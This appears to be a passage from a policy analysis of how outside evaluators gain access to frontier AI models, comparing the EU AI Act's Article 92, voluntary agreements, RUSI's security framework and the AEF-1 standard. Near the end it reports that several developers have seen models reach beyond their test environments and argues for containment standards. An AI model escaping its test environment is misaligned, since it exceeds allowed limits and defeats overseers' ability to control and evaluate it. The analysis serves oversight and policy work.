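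The institute's record shows that companies will often cooperate with a capable government team without a legal order, but it leaves open whether they would hand over records that embarrassed them. In 2025, the UK government acknowledged that outside assessors struggled to get the information they needed.

| Arrangement | Can the developer refuse? | Who chooses the reviewer? | What access does it require? |
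|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Only at the risk of a fine | The Commission | Whatever suits the evaluation, up to employee level |
| EU Code of Practice | It can decline to sign or use an exception | Usually the developer | "Sufficient" access |
| White House accord | Yes | The developer | Not defined |
| CAISI and UK agreements | Yes | The government | Whatever the two sides negotiate |
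| California's SB 53 | Yes | The developer | None, but the developer must disclose outside evaluators' role |

### Proposals for common terms

Even willing companies and reviewers negotiate many terms from scratch. In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, proposed a shared framework for private evaluators and independent researchers. Hurel and colleagues developed it through three online workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI developers. Google supported the project.

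RUSI's framework sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. It draws on the work of Charnock and colleagues but moves raw chains of thought from the black-box level to the grey-box level. If a contract granted only "black-box access", a reviewer could read the model's reasoning under Charnock and colleagues' definition but not under RUSI's, so a contract should list the actual records.

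The framework then matches kinds of access with seven security risks:

- Theft of a model.
- Reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it.
- Tampering with it.
- Bypassing its safeguards.
- Accidental exposure of sensitive material.
- Stolen login details.
- Access that continues after it should have ended.

It proposes technical, procedural and contractual protections for each risk and specifies whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them. These protections follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and limiting how long it lasts.

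An access agreement needs both a guaranteed minimum period and a definite end. The EU's code provides for 20 business days to give the evaluator time to do good work. RUSI's framework limits how long access lasts to protect the developer, because an old login is a security risk.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in its AEF-1 standard. Transluce plans to use the standard at OpenAI. AEF-1 is particularly useful for publication because RUSI's framework concentrates on security.

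Common minimum standards for access could also strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. If evaluators negotiate separately, a developer can choose whoever accepts the least access. But a voluntary standard works only if evaluators are willing to refuse terms that fall below it. Apollo said OpenAI's terms fell short of Apollo's own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but it went ahead with the pilot.

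### Would compulsory access be better?

The main argument for compulsory access is that voluntary access is weakest when a reviewer most needs it, because a company with a serious problem can refuse access or narrow its scope. In the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI, OpenAI could decide what "initial access" meant. Under Article 92, the Commission would decide, and the developer would have to comply or go to court.

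Developers can reasonably object that every additional person with access is a security risk. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. METR's security failures in 2026 also showed that careful reviewers can make mistakes.

Most of RUSI's examples of security failures did not involve outside evaluators. They include a Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, criminals who used AI to write ransomware, and hackers who stole login tokens from a chatbot company. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They recommend matching protections to the risks of each evaluation instead of restricting access for all of them.

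The security objection is therefore a better argument for controlling how reviewers work than for keeping them out, since an inspector can study weights on the developer's computers without taking a copy. The model under test is a separate danger. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all reported models reaching beyond their test environments. The EU regulation requires experts to protect confidential information, but it sets no specific standard for containing a model during a test. It should set one, especially if inspectors will run versions without safeguards.

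Scarce expertise is a harder problem, even though the work would not need many people. If each of the accord's six companies had one assessment a year as large as Apollo's pilot, the assessments would take about 600 person-weeks in total, or 13 full-time staff working 46 weeks a year. Five such assessments per company each year would take about 65 staff.

Experts who are both skilled and independent are hard to find. METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire and Accenture all had agreements with AI developers in 2026. The Commission would have to consider those agreements before appointing staff from these organizations, along with any previous work an expert has done for the Commission itself. A strict reading of independence could exclude many of the people who know how to examine these systems, while a loose one could admit reviewers with the close ties that SE Gyges criticizes at METR.

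In the long run, governments could train and pay their own inspectors, as bank regulators do. Desai adds that technical researchers and professional auditors have different skills, and that neither group can necessarily assess every part of an AI company. An inspection team probably needs both. Governments would also have to compete with AI companies' salaries, which will probably be hard, given the complaints about the AI Office's resources.

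Compulsory audits could also become a formality. Desai gives the example of an audit firm that accepts a narrow scope, tests a few controls and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. The danger is greater if the firm helped design the controls.

A legal power of inspection would make it harder for a company to limit the scope of a review, but an official result could give more false reassurance than a private one. If the Commission found that a developer had met its duties under the Act, many people would take this to mean that its models were safe. The Commission has to tell the developer what access it wants and why, but nothing in Article 92 or the regulation requires it to tell the public. Readers might then know less about the limits of an official inspection than about those of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. The Commission could largely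 avoid this by publishing the scope of each evaluation with its result, including which important records it did not examine.
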